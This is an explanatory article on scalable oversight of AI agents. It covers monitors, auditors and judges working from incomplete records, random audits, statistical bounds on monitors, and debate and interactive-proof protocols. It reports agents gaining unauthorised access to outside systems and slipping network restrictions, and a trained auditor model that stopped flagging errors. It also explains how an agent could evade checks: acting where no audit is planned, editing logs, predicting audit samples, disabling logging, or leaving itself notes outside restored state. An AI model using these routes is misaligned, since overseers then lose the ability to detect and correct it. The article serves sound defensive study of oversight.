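# Final Verdicts on Incomplete Records in AI Oversight

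## Final verdicts, partial records and the overseer's problem

Scalable oversight is the supervision of AI systems whose work the overseer cannot fully check alone. The overseer may be a person, a team or another program, and it must decide whether a system's past or current actions are acceptable. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) quotes two meanings of the term. In 2016 Amodei and colleagues used it for the problem of making good use of limited human oversight when training a model. In 2022 Bowman and colleagues used it for the supervision of systems that might outperform people at most of the skills a task requires. Later authors sometimes merge the shortage of attention in the first meaning with the shortage of ability in the second. For example, *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) credits the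 2016 paper with a question about evaluators weaker than the system they evaluate. Bodkin and colleagues expect the shortage of attention to come first, because AI systems can produce more work than reviewers have time to check long before any single piece is too difficult for experts to understand.

Either shortage can force an overseer to decide with only part of the evidence, as can a deadline or a log that nobody kept. It is then hard to know when such a decision can be final.

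### Monitor, auditor and judge

A monitor follows a run (one attempt by an AI system at a task) while it is in progress. The Indian Express' *When AI agents slip the leash* describes monitoring as watching what an agent does as it acts, not only checking the result afterward. A monitor can therefore still prevent something, but it has to work without knowing how the run will end.

An auditor chooses which records to examine, usually after the events they describe. In the comprehension audits that Bodkin and colleagues propose, independent auditors pick a piece of an AI laboratory's research and question the people responsible for it, who must explain it without AI assistance. These audits test the staff's understanding, using the code as material for the questions.

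*A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (You, Cai and colleagues, 2026) describes the ordinary language-model judge as a function, ŷ = J(x, C), where x is the thing under evaluation, C is the context supplied with it (such as a grading rubric, a reference answer or part of a log) and ŷ is the verdict. Apart from what it learned in training, the judge has only x and C to go on. The survey is mostly about a newer kind of judge that can look for more information before it answers.

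Authors use these names differently, and one program can fill several of the roles. In the training protocol of *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (2026), for instance, the "auditor" is a lightweight screen that flags answers it classifies as wrong. A judge that takes far more resources to run reviews every flagged answer and a random sample of the rest.

### Records and verdicts

The record of a run is everything anyone could consult about it: messages, reasoning, tool calls, results and later events. A prefix is the part of the record that exists at the moment of judgment. A completion is one way the prefix could continue to a full record. Most prefixes have many completions, some acceptable and some not.

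A final verdict is a decision that no later evidence may change, while a provisional verdict remains open to revision. Abstention is an explicit answer that the evidence does not settle the question. Because a final verdict cannot be revised, issuing one on the record so far is safe only if it would be correct for every continuation of the record that the overseer's assumptions allow.

A small protocol in *Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt* (2026) uses all of these. It covers withdrawing an AI agent's permission to use tools when several gateways (programs that pass the agent's requests to the tools) must each enforce the withdrawal. While receipts from some gateways are outstanding, the monitor gives the provisional verdict "partial". If the observation period has closed and evidence about the effects is missing, it abstains with the verdict "indeterminate". The monitor declares the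 withdrawal complete only after the deadline, and only if it has every receipt and full evidence that the gateways refused all requests. Any request that a gateway let through counts as a violation, and a late receipt does not clear it.

A false alarm is a verdict of violation on an acceptable run, and a miss is a verdict of acceptable on a run that contains a violation. The number of false alarms can depend on what the judge sees. *Widening Harm Evaluation Coverage with a Judge That Reads the World* (Setia, Neekhra and Gupta, 2026) compares a judge that reads an agent's trajectory, the log of its actions and messages, with a judge that inspects the files and settings the agent left behind. On 86 harmless episodes, the trajectory judge raised 6 false alarms and the environment judge raised 14. When a judge never observed the relevant evidence, Setia and colleagues record an abstention rather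 than "no harm". They also report coverage, the share of cases that received any verdict, next to every detection rate. This is necessary because a judge that abstains on every hard case will make very few errors.

A monitor is sound if its definite verdicts are never wrong under the stated assumptions. *Sound Distributed Runtime Verification under Incomplete Evidence* (Kekatos, Mitra and colleagues, 2026), which studies monitors that combine reports from several machines, points out that a monitor that always answers "unknown" is sound. It rules out such monitors by also requiring the correct answer within a bounded delay whenever no evidence is missing. The error it treats as most serious is a special case of the miss, in which the monitor reports no violation and certifies its evidence as complete even though a violation has occurred. The recipient cannot distinguish this report from one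 on a clean system.

### Four gaps in the evidence

Suppose a company asks a coding agent to upgrade a software library in its billing service, get the tests to pass and submit the change for approval. An overseer of this run can lack evidence in four different ways.

A monitor may have to give a verdict before the events that would settle it have happened. An agent doing an upgrade might switch off a failing test at step forty and leave a note that it will switch the test back on afterward. It may then do so, or it may submit the change with the test still off. A monitor that has to decide at step forty-one cannot tell which will happen, however closely it studies the first forty steps. Later events can also change what earlier ones mean. *Actor, Judge, or Teacher?* (2026) describes a household task in which an agent opens a microwave. The action seems to contribute little when the judge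 sees only the immediate feedback, but the judge's score for it rises to 0.66 when the visible steps include heating a mug, and to 0.76 when the judge sees the whole trajectory. Harm can also appear later than the action that causes it. In a keylogging task that Setia and colleagues ran, the effect was still latent when the environment reader checked. For this reason, *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) warns against assuming that results from readers of finished reasoning will hold for a monitor that must intervene before there is a conclusion to read.

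In other cases, the events happened but nobody recorded them. For example, an agent may run a build script that copies a file of passwords to an outside server. The log contains only the command and a success code, because the company did not log network traffic. Missing evidence of this kind is hard to notice. Kekatos and colleagues observe that a monitor cannot distinguish an idle machine from one whose reports never arrived, and the environment reader of Setia and colleagues could not tell a deleted document from one that had never existed. Evidence can also be missing because an agent edited its own activity logs, a cause that Chetan Arora of Monash University raised in an interview with The Indian Express.

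Some of these gaps are deliberate. Willing (2026), in *OpenAI Wants Enterprises to Trust Its Frontier Models With Sensitive Customer Data*, explains that under zero data retention, a provider processes a customer's data in real time and discards it at once. OpenAI acknowledges that harmful intentions often become clear only when someone views several interactions together, but also that requiring organisations to let the provider keep sensitive content conflicts with many organisations' security obligations. A log may also be unaltered and still lack the fact that matters. *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (2026) distinguishes a record's integrity from its answerability, and predicts diminishing returns from adding log entries that do not state how events relate to one another. In the billing example, a perfect list of the agent's commands might never show which instruction, if any,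 authorised a given command.

A third possibility is that the record contains the evidence but nobody has read it. For example, one line several thousand lines into the tool output shows that the agent deleted a backup table, but the reviewer read only the agent's summary and the list of changed code. This happens at scale. According to Mediafax's *OpenAI suspendă activitățile de antrenare ale celor mai avansate modele AI*, a Romanian news report, an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to an Australian health-services portal on June 18, 2026, and OpenAI identified the incident on August 11 while reviewing its models' activity. The News International's *OpenAI reveals new detail on Australia Medicare hack probe* (2026) puts the cost of reviewing data related to attacks by OpenAI's agents at more than US$500,000 a day.

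Judges also miss evidence because nobody gives it to them. Setia and colleagues give the example of an agent that emails a slide deck to the group its user named. The trajectory looks like routine office work, but the group's membership list includes an external address. Anyone with access to the mail system could look up that list.

*We Can’t Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here’s What It Will Take* (Srikumar and Nguyen, 2026) considers it impractical for a bank to keep and process every reasoning step and tool call of its agents. It recommends more selective logs, citing the network-security practice of logging, for example, one packet of traffic in a thousand. This is a sensible way to save storage and processing, but evidence that would otherwise have been kept unread is never recorded, so an auditor who later needs it will not find it.

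Finally, the overseer may have read everything and be unable to evaluate it. Suppose the agent rewrites the code that locks a customer's account during a charge. A reviewer reads every line but doesn't see that the service charges the same card twice when two processes run in a rare order. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) distinguishes work outside the reviewer's expertise, as here, from work done faster than anyone can review. In Srikumar and Nguyen's bank example, a reviewer must decide whether an agent's handling of a client was a defensible judgment or a discriminatory one, and skill at sorting alerts doesn't help with that. An overseer may also simply misread the record. Mediafax reports that OpenAI found it had handled some alerts this way, taking an agent's failure to get the information it wanted as a sign that its attempt at outside access had failed, when requests had gone out.

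It is often impossible to tell from a miss alone which gap caused it. *trajectory-judge* (2026) addresses this by labelling each fault in a test set according to whether it reaches the judge's input. If it doesn't, a more capable judge reading the same input would also have missed it. Such labels are rarely available outside a laboratory. Huamani and Burke (2026) report in *OpenAI says its models engaged with US government websites* that the research lab Transluce came across data on the open web with new details of what OpenAI's agents had done on government sites, and alerted the company. An outsider in that position can hardly know whether the developer lacked the evidence or had not yet reviewed it.

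### What a verdict sets off

Finality matters because people and programs act on verdicts. A client pays a contractor once a judge accepts the code. An alarm ends a run that may be hours into its work. In training, developers turn verdicts into rewards, the scores that training adjusts a model to increase. You et al. list reinforcement learning, model comparison and the filtering of synthetic data among the existing uses of language-model judges. Once a miss has served as a reward, it has changed the model, and correcting the verdict does not undo the change. Bodkin et al. similarly argue that when flawed research code finds its way into a trained model, the remedy is retraining, which is expensive, and the flaw may not be detectable in the first place.

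A verdict is final if no later evidence may reopen it, but the actions taken on it may still be reversible. An overseer can issue a final verdict that a run broke a rule, and the operator can still remove the offending change and resume the run from a saved state. OpenAI describes pausing access to a model after finding problems during a limited deployment, then restoring it under monitoring after building new evaluations and strengthening the safeguards. By contrast, after an agent in training slipped past its network restrictions on September 20, 2026, Mediafax reports that OpenAI decided not to return the model involved to training and would instead resume research with a new run.

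The opposite combination, a provisional verdict with an irreversible consequence, is more dangerous. A judge may call its approval provisional, but if the approval releases a payment and the recipient empties the account, revising the verdict does little good. Srikumar and Nguyen report that the share of "action" tools, which let agents edit files, run code or carry out financial transactions, rose from 27% to 65% between November 2024 and February 2026, so there are now more opportunities for this to happen. In the comprehension audit, by contrast, both the verdict and its consequence can be reversed. A failed audit halts the work and any release that depends on it until the contributors have remedied the failure, and they may appeal.

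Waiting for more evidence also has a downside. According to OpenAI's account in Mediafax, monitoring in the September incident detected the outside access after about 15 minutes and a human reviewer began work three minutes later, but the run stopped only after about two and a half hours. An overseer who wants time to think can place a hold, which temporarily stops an action without giving a verdict on it, but someone has to be ready to impose it.

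A better procedure, meaning a better way of selecting, ordering or combining what the overseer can already obtain, may close some of the four gaps, while others need more evidence. It seems most likely to help with unread records, because the evidence exists and a random audit, which inspects a part of the record chosen by chance after the record is fixed, gives every part some chance of being inspected. It seems least likely to help with unrecorded events, because any rule based only on the record must treat a safe run and a harmful run alike when both leave the same record. *Post-Audit Mirage* (2026) derives an error bound for this limit. For events still to come, an overseer who can wait will get more evidence. The gap between reading and understanding is the hardest to place. The best-known procedure for it is debate, in which AI systems argue for and against a claim and a person assesses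 the arguments instead of the task itself. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* rates the evidence for debate as primarily theoretical.

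## Random inspection of a finished record and guesses about an unfinished one

An agent has finished a run of 100 recorded steps, and an auditor has time to read 10 of them. Another agent has just copied a customer database at step 50 of its run, and a monitor must give an immediate verdict on whether the run contains a violation. Both overseers see only part of a record, and both could use chance, the auditor to pick which steps to read and the monitor to pick a verdict. Chance helps the auditor a great deal, but a few lines of algebra prove that it can't help the monitor.

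### Reading 10 steps out of 100

If the auditor always reads every tenth step, an agent that has learned this pattern can do its damage at step 7 and avoid detection every time. A more sophisticated choice of steps has the same weakness if the agent can predict it. *BRA-Audit* (2026), a method for allocating a limited audit budget across a system of several language-model agents, picks its audit points before execution to minimise the unchecked information that later steps inherit. This is a sensible way to stop an honest mistake from spreading, but an agent that could work out the plan could misbehave where no audit was planned.

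Suppose instead that the auditor waits until the run is over and then draws 10 steps in secret, with every set of 10 equally likely. Let n be the number of steps, k the number the auditor reads and m the number of bad steps. There are C(n, k) possible selections, where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. A selection that misses every bad step must take all k of its steps from the n − m good ones, and there are C(n − m, k) ways to do that. The chance of finding at least one bad step is therefore

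1 − C(n − m, k) / C(n, k).

With a single bad step, the fraction simplifies to (n − k)/n, which is 90/100, so the auditor finds the step 10% of the time. The chance of finding at least one bad step rises to 19% with two bad steps and 42% with five. With 20, the fraction is 80/100 × 79/99 × … × 71/91, or about 0.095, so the chance is about 90.5%.

No other way of drawing 10 of the 100 steps can guarantee more than a 10% chance of catching a single bad step. Under any method, the steps' chances of selection add up to 10, so at least one step has a chance of 10% or less, and an agent that knows the method but not the draw can act there. An auditor with good instincts about suspicious steps may do better in practice, but has no guarantee against an agent that knows those instincts. Taking one random step from each block of ten keeps the 10% guarantee. An agent with 20 bad steps does best by putting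 two in every block, and the inspection then finds at least one 89% of the time. It always finds one if the bad steps fill a whole block.

Bodkin and colleagues want at least some of their comprehension audits to use random or stratified selection, so that trends in the results are meaningful. Auditors can choose the others for importance or novelty, or because automated metrics suggest that no human looked closely. If 25% of audits would end in failure, they calculate, 17 audits in a quarter have a 99% chance of including at least one failure. When the pool of work is large, each draw is nearly independent, so the chance is about 1 − 0.75¹⁷, or 0.992. If only 1% would end in failure, the same confidence takes 459 audits. Random inspection is therefore much better at finding habits than single acts, which is a limitation in AI oversight because copying one password file may do all the harm.

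### One prefix with two endings

After the agent copies the database at step 50, the run could continue in at least two ways. The agent could send the copy to the company's backup server, completing an authorised backup, or it could send the data to an outside address. Suppose the first 50 steps, including the agent's written reasoning, are identical in both cases.

Any rule the monitor follows then amounts to a probability q of answering "violation" on this prefix. The monitor raises a false alarm on the authorised backup with probability q and misses the theft with probability 1 − q. These probabilities add up to 1, so the larger is at least one half. A monitor that always answers "violation" is wrong about every backup, one that never does is wrong about every theft, and one that tosses a fair coin is wrong half the time about each. The same limit applies to a more capable model.

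The auditor's random draw determines which evidence the auditor sees, and the auditor recognises a bad step on reading it. The monitor's random draw just picks an answer and adds no information about step 51, so it can only reduce errors under one ending by increasing them under the other.

### When the prefixes differ a little

Real prefixes are rarely identical. An agent that intends to steal a database may behave differently beforehand, for example by switching off network logging. The argument above extends to these cases if we measure how much the prefixes differ.

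Let P be the probability distribution of prefixes in acceptable runs and Q the distribution in runs that contain a violation. For each prefix x, let φ(x) be the probability that the monitor answers "violation". This is how *Human-AI-Powered Hypothesis Testing* (2026) defines a randomised test, as a function that assigns each observation a probability of rejecting the hypothesis. A rule without any randomness is the special case in which φ(x) is always 0 or 1. Adding up over all prefixes,

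false-alarm rate = Σ P(x) φ(x)

miss rate = Σ Q(x) (1 − φ(x)) = 1 − Σ Q(x) φ(x)

and so

false-alarm rate + miss rate = 1 − Σ φ(x) (Q(x) − P(x)).

To make the two errors as small as possible together, the monitor has to make the last sum as large as possible. It does so by setting φ(x) to 1 wherever Q(x) is greater than P(x) and to 0 elsewhere. Call the first group of prefixes A. The sum is then Q(A) − P(A), and no other group of prefixes gives a larger difference, since adding a prefix from outside A never increases it and leaving out one from A reduces it. The difference Q(A) − P(A) is the total variation distance between P and Q, or TV for short. Hence, for every rule,

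false-alarm rate + miss rate ≥ 1 − TV.

Statisticians call this Le Cam's lemma. *Towards Better Statistical Understanding of Watermarking LLMs* (2024) states it as an equality, because the rule that returns "violation" exactly on A reaches the bound. The proof allows φ(x) to take any value between 0 and 1, so randomized rules cannot beat the bound either.

The total variation distance (TV) is the largest gap between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. Here, it is the largest difference in how often any feature of a prefix, however complicated, occurs in violating and acceptable runs. It is 0 when the two kinds of run produce the same prefixes equally often, as in the database example, and 1 when no prefix can come from both. The lecture notes *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2023) state more generally that any test has a positive probability of error unless the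 two distributions have essentially no overlap. For a monitor, this lack of overlap is the probabilistic version of the condition that a final verdict must be correct for every completion the assumptions allow.

If TV is 0.6, the two error rates must add up to at least 0.4, so at least one of them must be 0.2 or more. TV would be 0.6 if, for example, 70% of thieving agents switched off network logging before the copy, 10% of agents making backups did so too, and the prefixes differed in no other way. A monitor that answers "violation" whenever logging is off would then have a false-alarm rate of 10% and a miss rate of 30%, which add up to the minimum of 0.4.

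If the company insists on missing no more than 5% of thefts, the monitor must also answer "violation" on a random five-sixths of the prefixes with logging still on, which raises its false-alarm rate to 85%. The bound alone would permit a rate of 35%, but it limits only the sum of the miss and false-alarm rates and does not guarantee that every split of that sum is achievable.

An agent can also lower TV. If it knows that monitors check the logging setting, it can leave logging on and still steal the database, which moves TV toward zero. A TV of 0.6 measured on past agents therefore may not hold for an agent trained against the monitor.

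More observations help when each carries some information. *The Verification Tax* (2026) uses Le Cam's bound to set a minimum sample size for AI audits in which errors are rare. At an error rate of 1%, it gives a minimum of 15 samples for detection and a figure of 10,000 for nonparametric estimation (measuring errors without assuming a formula for them). At an error rate of 25%, the two figures are 223 and 250,000. Detecting a problem can thus take far fewer samples than measuring its size. The calculation changes if auditors decide after each sample whether to take another. More observations don't help when the prefixes match exactly, as in the database case, because TV is still 0 after a thousand runs.

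### Abstention and base rates

The bound assumes that the monitor always answers "violation" or "acceptable". A monitor that may also abstain can avoid both errors in the database case by abstaining every time. The algebra shows what it pays. If the monitor abstains on a fraction a of violating runs, these runs drop out of the miss rate and the bound becomes

false-alarm rate + miss rate + a ≥ 1 − TV.

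The same inequality holds when a is the fraction of acceptable runs on which the monitor abstains. With TV at 0.6, a monitor that never errs must abstain on at least 40% of each kind of run. In the logging example, it must abstain on every run, because both logging settings occur in both kinds.

Abstention escapes the bound by leaving some runs undecided, but somebody still has to decide whether the copy may leave the building, either by placing a hold or by letting the agent continue. Rewarding abstention also has a known hazard, which is that the model can learn to abstain too often. In *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*, a code-writing model was trained with a reward of 0.1 for abstaining, 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. It abstained on 97.5% of validation tasks, while wrong answers fell to 1% of all samples and correct ones to 1.5%. On a separate benchmark, it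 abstained on all 400 tasks. A judge trained with a similar reward could well do the same.

Knowing the base rate, the share of runs that contain a violation, is more useful. Suppose that 1% of the runs that reach the ambiguous step 50 end in theft. A monitor that always answers "acceptable" is then right 99% of the time. It never raises a false alarm but misses every theft, so its false-alarm rate of 0 and miss rate of 1 add up to 1 as before. The monitor can use the base rate to choose the answer that is more likely to be right, but it still can't tell how a particular run will end.

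*When Machine Learning Gets Personal* (2025) treats the two possibilities as equally likely, so the lowest average error any rule can achieve is ½(1 − TV). This is 50% for identical prefixes, no better than guessing, and 20% when TV is 0.6. With unequal base rates, the lowest average error can be much lower but much less informative. In 10,000 runs with 100 thefts, a monitor using the logging rule flags 70 of the thefts and 990 of the backups, so fewer than 7% of its alarms are real. It makes 1,020 errors, while a monitor that never raises an alarm makes 100.

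Few companies would prefer the silent monitor on those grounds, because a stolen database costs far more than an interrupted backup. If a theft costs 500 times as much as a false alarm and the base rate is 1%, it makes sense to stop every one of these runs, even when the prefix shows nothing unusual. Base rates and costs can justify an action in this way, but they don't make it safe to call the verdict behind it final. They are also only as reliable as the past runs they came from. The base rate may be different for an agent that is under new pressure to steal, or one that has learned in training to look harmless at step 50.

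### Checking the auditor at random

Most AI oversight deals with many pieces of work at once, and a quick screen that is mostly right can spare reviewers a lot of work. But somebody has to check the screen. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* trains two language models together, a solver that writes code and an auditor that looks for errors in it. In one experiment with fixed rewards, the solver improved until most of its answers were correct, and the rewards then gave the auditor too little incentive to keep looking for errors. Halfway through training, the auditor flagged nothing in 99.7% of cases.

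The paper's game-theoretic model predicts something similar. In the model, the solver gains Ω from a persuasive wrong answer and loses D if the auditor inspects and exposes it. In the equilibrium where both sides randomise, the auditor inspects with probability Ω/D. Doubling the penalty halves the inspection rate but leaves the share of good answers unchanged, because that share depends only on the auditor's own rewards. Economists who study inspection games call this the paradox of penalties.

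The paper's training protocol, mentioned earlier, addresses this problem. Its judge is outside the auditor's control and could be a person, a debate between models or another trusted evaluator. (Debate has its own uses for random choice, as do protocols by which several monitors reach agreement.) During training, each task goes through these steps:

1. The solver submits an answer or abstains. Abstentions count as a separate outcome and never go to the judge.
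2. The auditor reads the answer and either flags it as wrong or leaves it unflagged.
3. The judge reviews every flagged answer. It also reviews each unflagged answer with probability ρ, independently of the others. The draw takes place after the answer and the flag are fixed, and neither model sees it.

Every submitted answer therefore has at least probability ρ of reaching the judge, whatever the auditor does, so an auditor that never flags anything can't hide the solver's errors indefinitely. With ρ = 0.05, there is a 95% chance that at least one of 59 unflagged errors reaches the judge. When the judge finds such an error, training can penalise both the solver that made it and the auditor that let it through. The paper compares this with economist David Rahman's 2012 result that occasional deliberate violations can keep a monitor honest.

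The judged answers are a biased sample, however, because the judge sees all the flagged answers and only a few of the others. Suppose that the solver submits 1,000 answers, 100 of them wrong, and the auditor flags 100 answers, 60 of them wrong. The other 40 errors are among the 900 unflagged answers. With ρ = 0.05, the judge reviews the 100 flagged answers and about 45 of the others, and on average finds 60 errors in the first group and 2 in the second. The error rate among the judged answers is then about 43% (62/145), while the true rate is 10%.

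Weighting corrects this. An unflagged answer enters the sample with probability ρ, so the estimate counts it 1/ρ times when it does enter and not at all when it doesn't. If its value is g (here 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a correct one), its average contribution is

ρ × (g/ρ) + (1 − ρ) × 0 = g,

which is what it would have contributed if the judge had reviewed everything. Flagged answers enter with certainty and have a weight of 1. At ρ = 0.05 the weight is 20, so the estimate becomes 60 + 2 × 20 = 100 errors in 1,000 answers. An unflagged answer that the judge didn't review carries no verdict, and the paper warns against storing it as verified correct.

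The estimate is right on average but can be far off in any one batch. The variance of a single unflagged answer's contribution is g²(1/ρ − 1), which is 19g² at ρ = 0.05. For the 40 missed errors together, the standard deviation is about 28 around the true total of 100. In 13% of batches, the random reviews would find none of the 40, and the estimate would be 60. Raising ρ to 0.2 lowers the standard deviation to about 13, but the judge must then review about 180 unflagged answers instead of 45.

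A larger ρ doesn't correct the judge's errors. Suppose the judge catches every wrong answer but also rejects 5% of the correct ones. There are 900 correct answers, so the estimate centres on 145 errors instead of 100, and it would still be 145 if the judge reviewed everything. The weighting estimates how many answers the judge would reject in the full set, which can differ from the number that are actually wrong.

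The judge's errors also affect whether the solver has a reason to behave. Leaving out randomness in the solver's own output, the paper's condition for deterrence is

D × (q_wrong × t − q_right × f) > Ω.

Here q_wrong and q_right are the probabilities that a wrong and a correct answer reach the judge. The judge rejects a wrong answer it reviews with probability t and a correct one with probability f. If t = 0.9, f = 0.1 and the auditor flags nothing, both kinds of answer reach the judge 5% of the time, so the bracket is 0.04 and the penalty D must exceed 25 times the gain Ω. With the same t and f and the auditor in the example above, 62% of wrong answers and about 9% of correct ones reach the judge, so a penalty a little under twice the gain is enough.

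A bad auditor can reverse the incentive. If it flags so many correct answers that half of them reach the judge, while wrong answers reach the judge only through the 5% random review, the bracket becomes 0.045 − 0.05, which is negative. Raising the penalty then makes wrong answers more attractive. Random review guarantees every error some chance of exposure, but whether that chance deters wrong answers depends on the rest of the inequality. All of these rates may also change as the models adapt to one another. The protocol remains a proposal, as the paper's experiments scored answers with executable tests and did not include random review.

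### What random inspection needs

The 10% and 90.5% in the first example hold only if the record is final before the auditor draws the sample. An agent that can edit its log after learning which steps the auditor chose will repair those steps. Election officials who check a random sample of paper ballots likewise depend on secure storage, because no sample can recover the right result from altered ballots. A run in progress has no complete record to sample, and a sample of the first 50 steps cannot include step 51.

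The agent must also be unable to predict which steps the auditor will select. Knowing that the auditor will read 10 steps, and that every set of 10 is equally likely, gives it no advantage. But if the auditor's software generates the selection from a number the agent can read, such as the run's identifier, the agent could gain a great deal by predicting the selection. Once the record is final and the agent can't alter it, the auditor can safely publish the selection.

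Finally, a fault must be visible to someone who reads the step. If the auditor recognises only half of the bad steps it reads, the chance of catching a single bad step falls from 10% to 5%. The chance falls much further when the fault lies in a combination of steps. Suppose the database run is over, the copy is at step 50 and the transfer at step 51, and each looks like routine work on its own. The auditor has to draw both steps, which has a probability of 10/100 × 9/99, or 0.9%. Reading 10 consecutive steps from a random starting point would raise this to 9.9%, but it would lower the chance of catching a plainly wrong action at step 1 from 10% to 1%.

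## Debate and interactive proofs

A random audit will usually miss a theft that is spread over two steps. Someone who knew where it was could name the two steps, and the auditor would need to read only those. Debate tries to get this help from a second AI system. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed it in 2018 as a way for a weak judge to settle claims about work the judge could not redo.

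### A dispute over eight numbers

Suppose a judge wants the total of 3, 8, 5, 1, 7, 2, 6 and 4 without reading them all. Debater A claims the total is 37. Debater B, who knows it is 36, disputes this.

1. The judge asks A for the totals of the first four and the last four numbers. A answers 17 and 20. The judge checks that these add up to 37, and B disputes the 20.
2. A splits the 20 into 9 for the first pair and 11 for the second. The judge checks the addition, and B disputes the 11.
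3. A splits the 11 into 6 and 5. The judge checks again, and B disputes the 5.
4. The judge looks up the eighth number, finds a 4 and rules against A.

The judge has read one number and checked three small additions. Each round halves the part in dispute, so a list of a million numbers would take 20 rounds but still only one lookup. The same halving works for a long computation. A states what the computer's memory held halfway through, B says whether the error comes before or after that point, and they keep halving until a single step remains for the judge to check.

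The method works because two correct parts can't add up to a false total. No matter how A splits the 37, at least one part is wrong, and B can follow the error down to a single number. If A had claimed 36 and given the true parts, any part that B disputed would have been correct and A would have won.

When A is lying, debate works only if B is both honest and able to find the lie. If B disputes the 17 in the first round, the judge ends up checking a correct number, and A wins with a false total. If B says nothing, or is working with A, the judge accepts 37. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, doubt that overseers can count on having such a B. Debate needs two systems with equal abilities and the right incentives, and one of them must be truthful. Irving and his co-authors had themselves tied this truthfulness to the assumption that lying is harder than refuting a lie. But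 a dishonest debater may be able to construct an argument whose flaw is very hard to find, which is known as the obfuscated arguments problem. In the example, B would be sure that 37 was wrong but unable to tell which half contained the error.

### What random challenges add

The judge could do without B by choosing a half at random in each round, but this would find the incorrect number only one time in eight. The judge would need 23 attempts for a 95% chance of finding it, which is more work than reading all eight numbers.

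Interactive proofs use chance more effectively. A powerful but untrusted prover tries to convince a weaker verifier of a statement. An honest prover must be able to convince the verifier of a true statement, and no prover may have more than a small chance of convincing it of a false one.

Rūsiņš Freivalds' check of a matrix product shows how a random challenge can let a verifier check a result with less work than computing it. The prover claims that Z is the product of two n × n matrices X and Y. The verifier draws a vector r of random zeros and ones, computes X(Yr) and Zr, and rejects if they differ. This takes about 3n² multiplications, while computing the product the ordinary way takes n³. For n = 1,000, that is about three million instead of a billion.

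If Z is wrong, the matrix XY − Z has a nonzero entry d in some row i and column j. Entry i of the vector (XY − Z)r then equals d × rⱼ plus terms that don't involve rⱼ. Whatever those terms add up to, at most one of rⱼ = 0 and rⱼ = 1 can make the total zero. Each check therefore catches a false product at least half the time, and the probability that a false product passes 20 independent checks is below one in a million. By contrast, if just one of Z's million entries were wrong, an auditor who read 20 random entries and could recognise an error would have a 0.002% chance of finding it. As with a random audit, the prover must fix Z before it learns r.

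### Human judgment as an oracle

Freivalds' check relies on the rules of multiplication, but nobody has comparable rules for deciding whether a contract clause is acceptable. Theorists therefore treat such judgments as an oracle, a black box that answers questions. The oracle may stand for a person's judgment or an outside database such as the web. A proof system relativizes if its guarantees hold for any oracle.

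Chen and colleagues give the example of a model that writes long legal contracts. Having an expert read a whole contract to produce one training label would cost too much, so the protocol must work with few human judgments. Debate relativizes, so a dispute can come down to a question for a person as easily as to a number on a list, and the judge asks only that question. The best-known theorem about proofs with a single prover, which covers the same class of problems as debate, does not relativize.

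Barbara, Chiesa and Guan proved in 2025 that no single-prover method can work efficiently for every computation that uses an oracle. For example, changing any one of eight human scores changes their total, so a verifier without an honest debater would have to ask for all eight. *How to Avoid Debate* gets around this result by making assumptions about either the computation or the oracle.

The first assumption is robustness. A computation is ε-robust if its result stays the same when up to a fraction ε of the oracle's answers change. The most economical protocol for this case has three steps:

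1. The prover runs the computation, records every question to the oracle with its answer, and sends the verifier a short cryptographic fingerprint of the record.
2. Using an established cryptographic protocol, the prover shows that it has a record with this fingerprint and that the record leads to the claimed result.
3. The verifier picks 2/ε entries at random, has the prover reveal them, and puts the same questions to the oracle.

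If the claimed result is false, robustness implies that more than a fraction ε of the recorded answers are wrong. The chance that the verifier's sample misses all of them is at most (1 − ε)^(2/ε), which is below 14%. If ε is 5% and there are 10,000 questions, the verifier asks the oracle only 40 of them. The formal guarantee, which also covers the cryptography, is an error probability of at most one half per run, which repetition reduces. This guarantee holds only against provers with realistic computing power. Chen and colleagues also have a protocol that is secure against provers with unlimited computing power, but it needs more oracle questions when some questions depend on earlier answers.

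They consider robustness natural when people supply the answers, because people make mistakes and a result that a few mistakes could overturn would mean little. They suggest making a task robust by rephrasing questions, or by asking several people and taking the majority. This deals with mistaken answers, but it doesn't help much with a rule under which one bad clause makes the whole contract unacceptable. Suppose five people judge each of 1,000 clauses, giving 5,000 answers, and all approve. Changing three answers about the same clause reverses the majority on that clause, and with it the result. The computation tolerates only two changed answers, so ε is 2/5,000 and 2/ε is 5,000, which means the verifier has to ask every question. The same problem arises when checking whether an agent broke a rule at any step of its run.

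The second assumption is that the oracle is a low-degree polynomial, in which case one oracle question is enough. The prover commits to a polynomial G that encodes its questions and a polynomial F that encodes the answers. F should equal O(G), where O is the oracle. If the prover has lied, F and O(G) are different polynomials. Two different polynomials of degree at most D agree on at most D points, so a verifier that picks a random point u from a far larger set will almost certainly find that F(u) differs from O(G(u)). The protocol's security depends on the assumption that a certain lattice problem is hard.

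Any finite database can be extended to a polynomial of this kind. But the random point u will usually lie outside the original entries, so someone has to be able to evaluate the extension there. This is feasible for a database, but it is hard to see how a person could answer the corresponding question about a contract.

### Rewinding the prover

The fingerprint in the robust protocol stops the prover from changing its record once it knows which entries the verifier wants. In *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding*, Guan, Kalai and colleagues (2026) replace the fingerprint with saving the model's state and restoring it later, which an overseer can do to an AI model but not to an outside party.

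The verifier saves the prover model's state just after the model has settled on its record, then asks for, say, entry 812. It then restores the saved state and asks for entry 4,077. The model has no memory of the first question, so its second answer can depend only on the saved state and the second question. The same is true for any other entry, so the answers all come from one fixed list, even if the model never wrote the list down, and the model cannot adapt a lie to earlier questions.

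For robust computations, this gives a proof that requires neither a truthful debater nor cryptography, and it holds even against provers with unlimited computing power. The number of oracle questions is again proportional to 1/ε. After preparing once for a given computation, the verifier needs time roughly proportional to the length of the input and output plus 1/ε, regardless of how long the computation is.

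The guarantee fails if the prover can store anything outside the state that the verifier restores. A model that can write to a file or message another model could leave itself a note about the first question. For an agent with tools, the overseer would have to restore everything the agent can write to and later read.

Guan and colleagues tested the protocol on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digit images. Their oracle was a small classifier that predicts the digit from six visible pixels and is right for 59.4% of random six-pixel selections. The computation ran the classifier on many such selections from one image and checked whether a majority of its predictions matched a proposed digit. They ran this on 50 images with between 256 and about 67 million selections, and set the chance of accepting a false result below one in a trillion.

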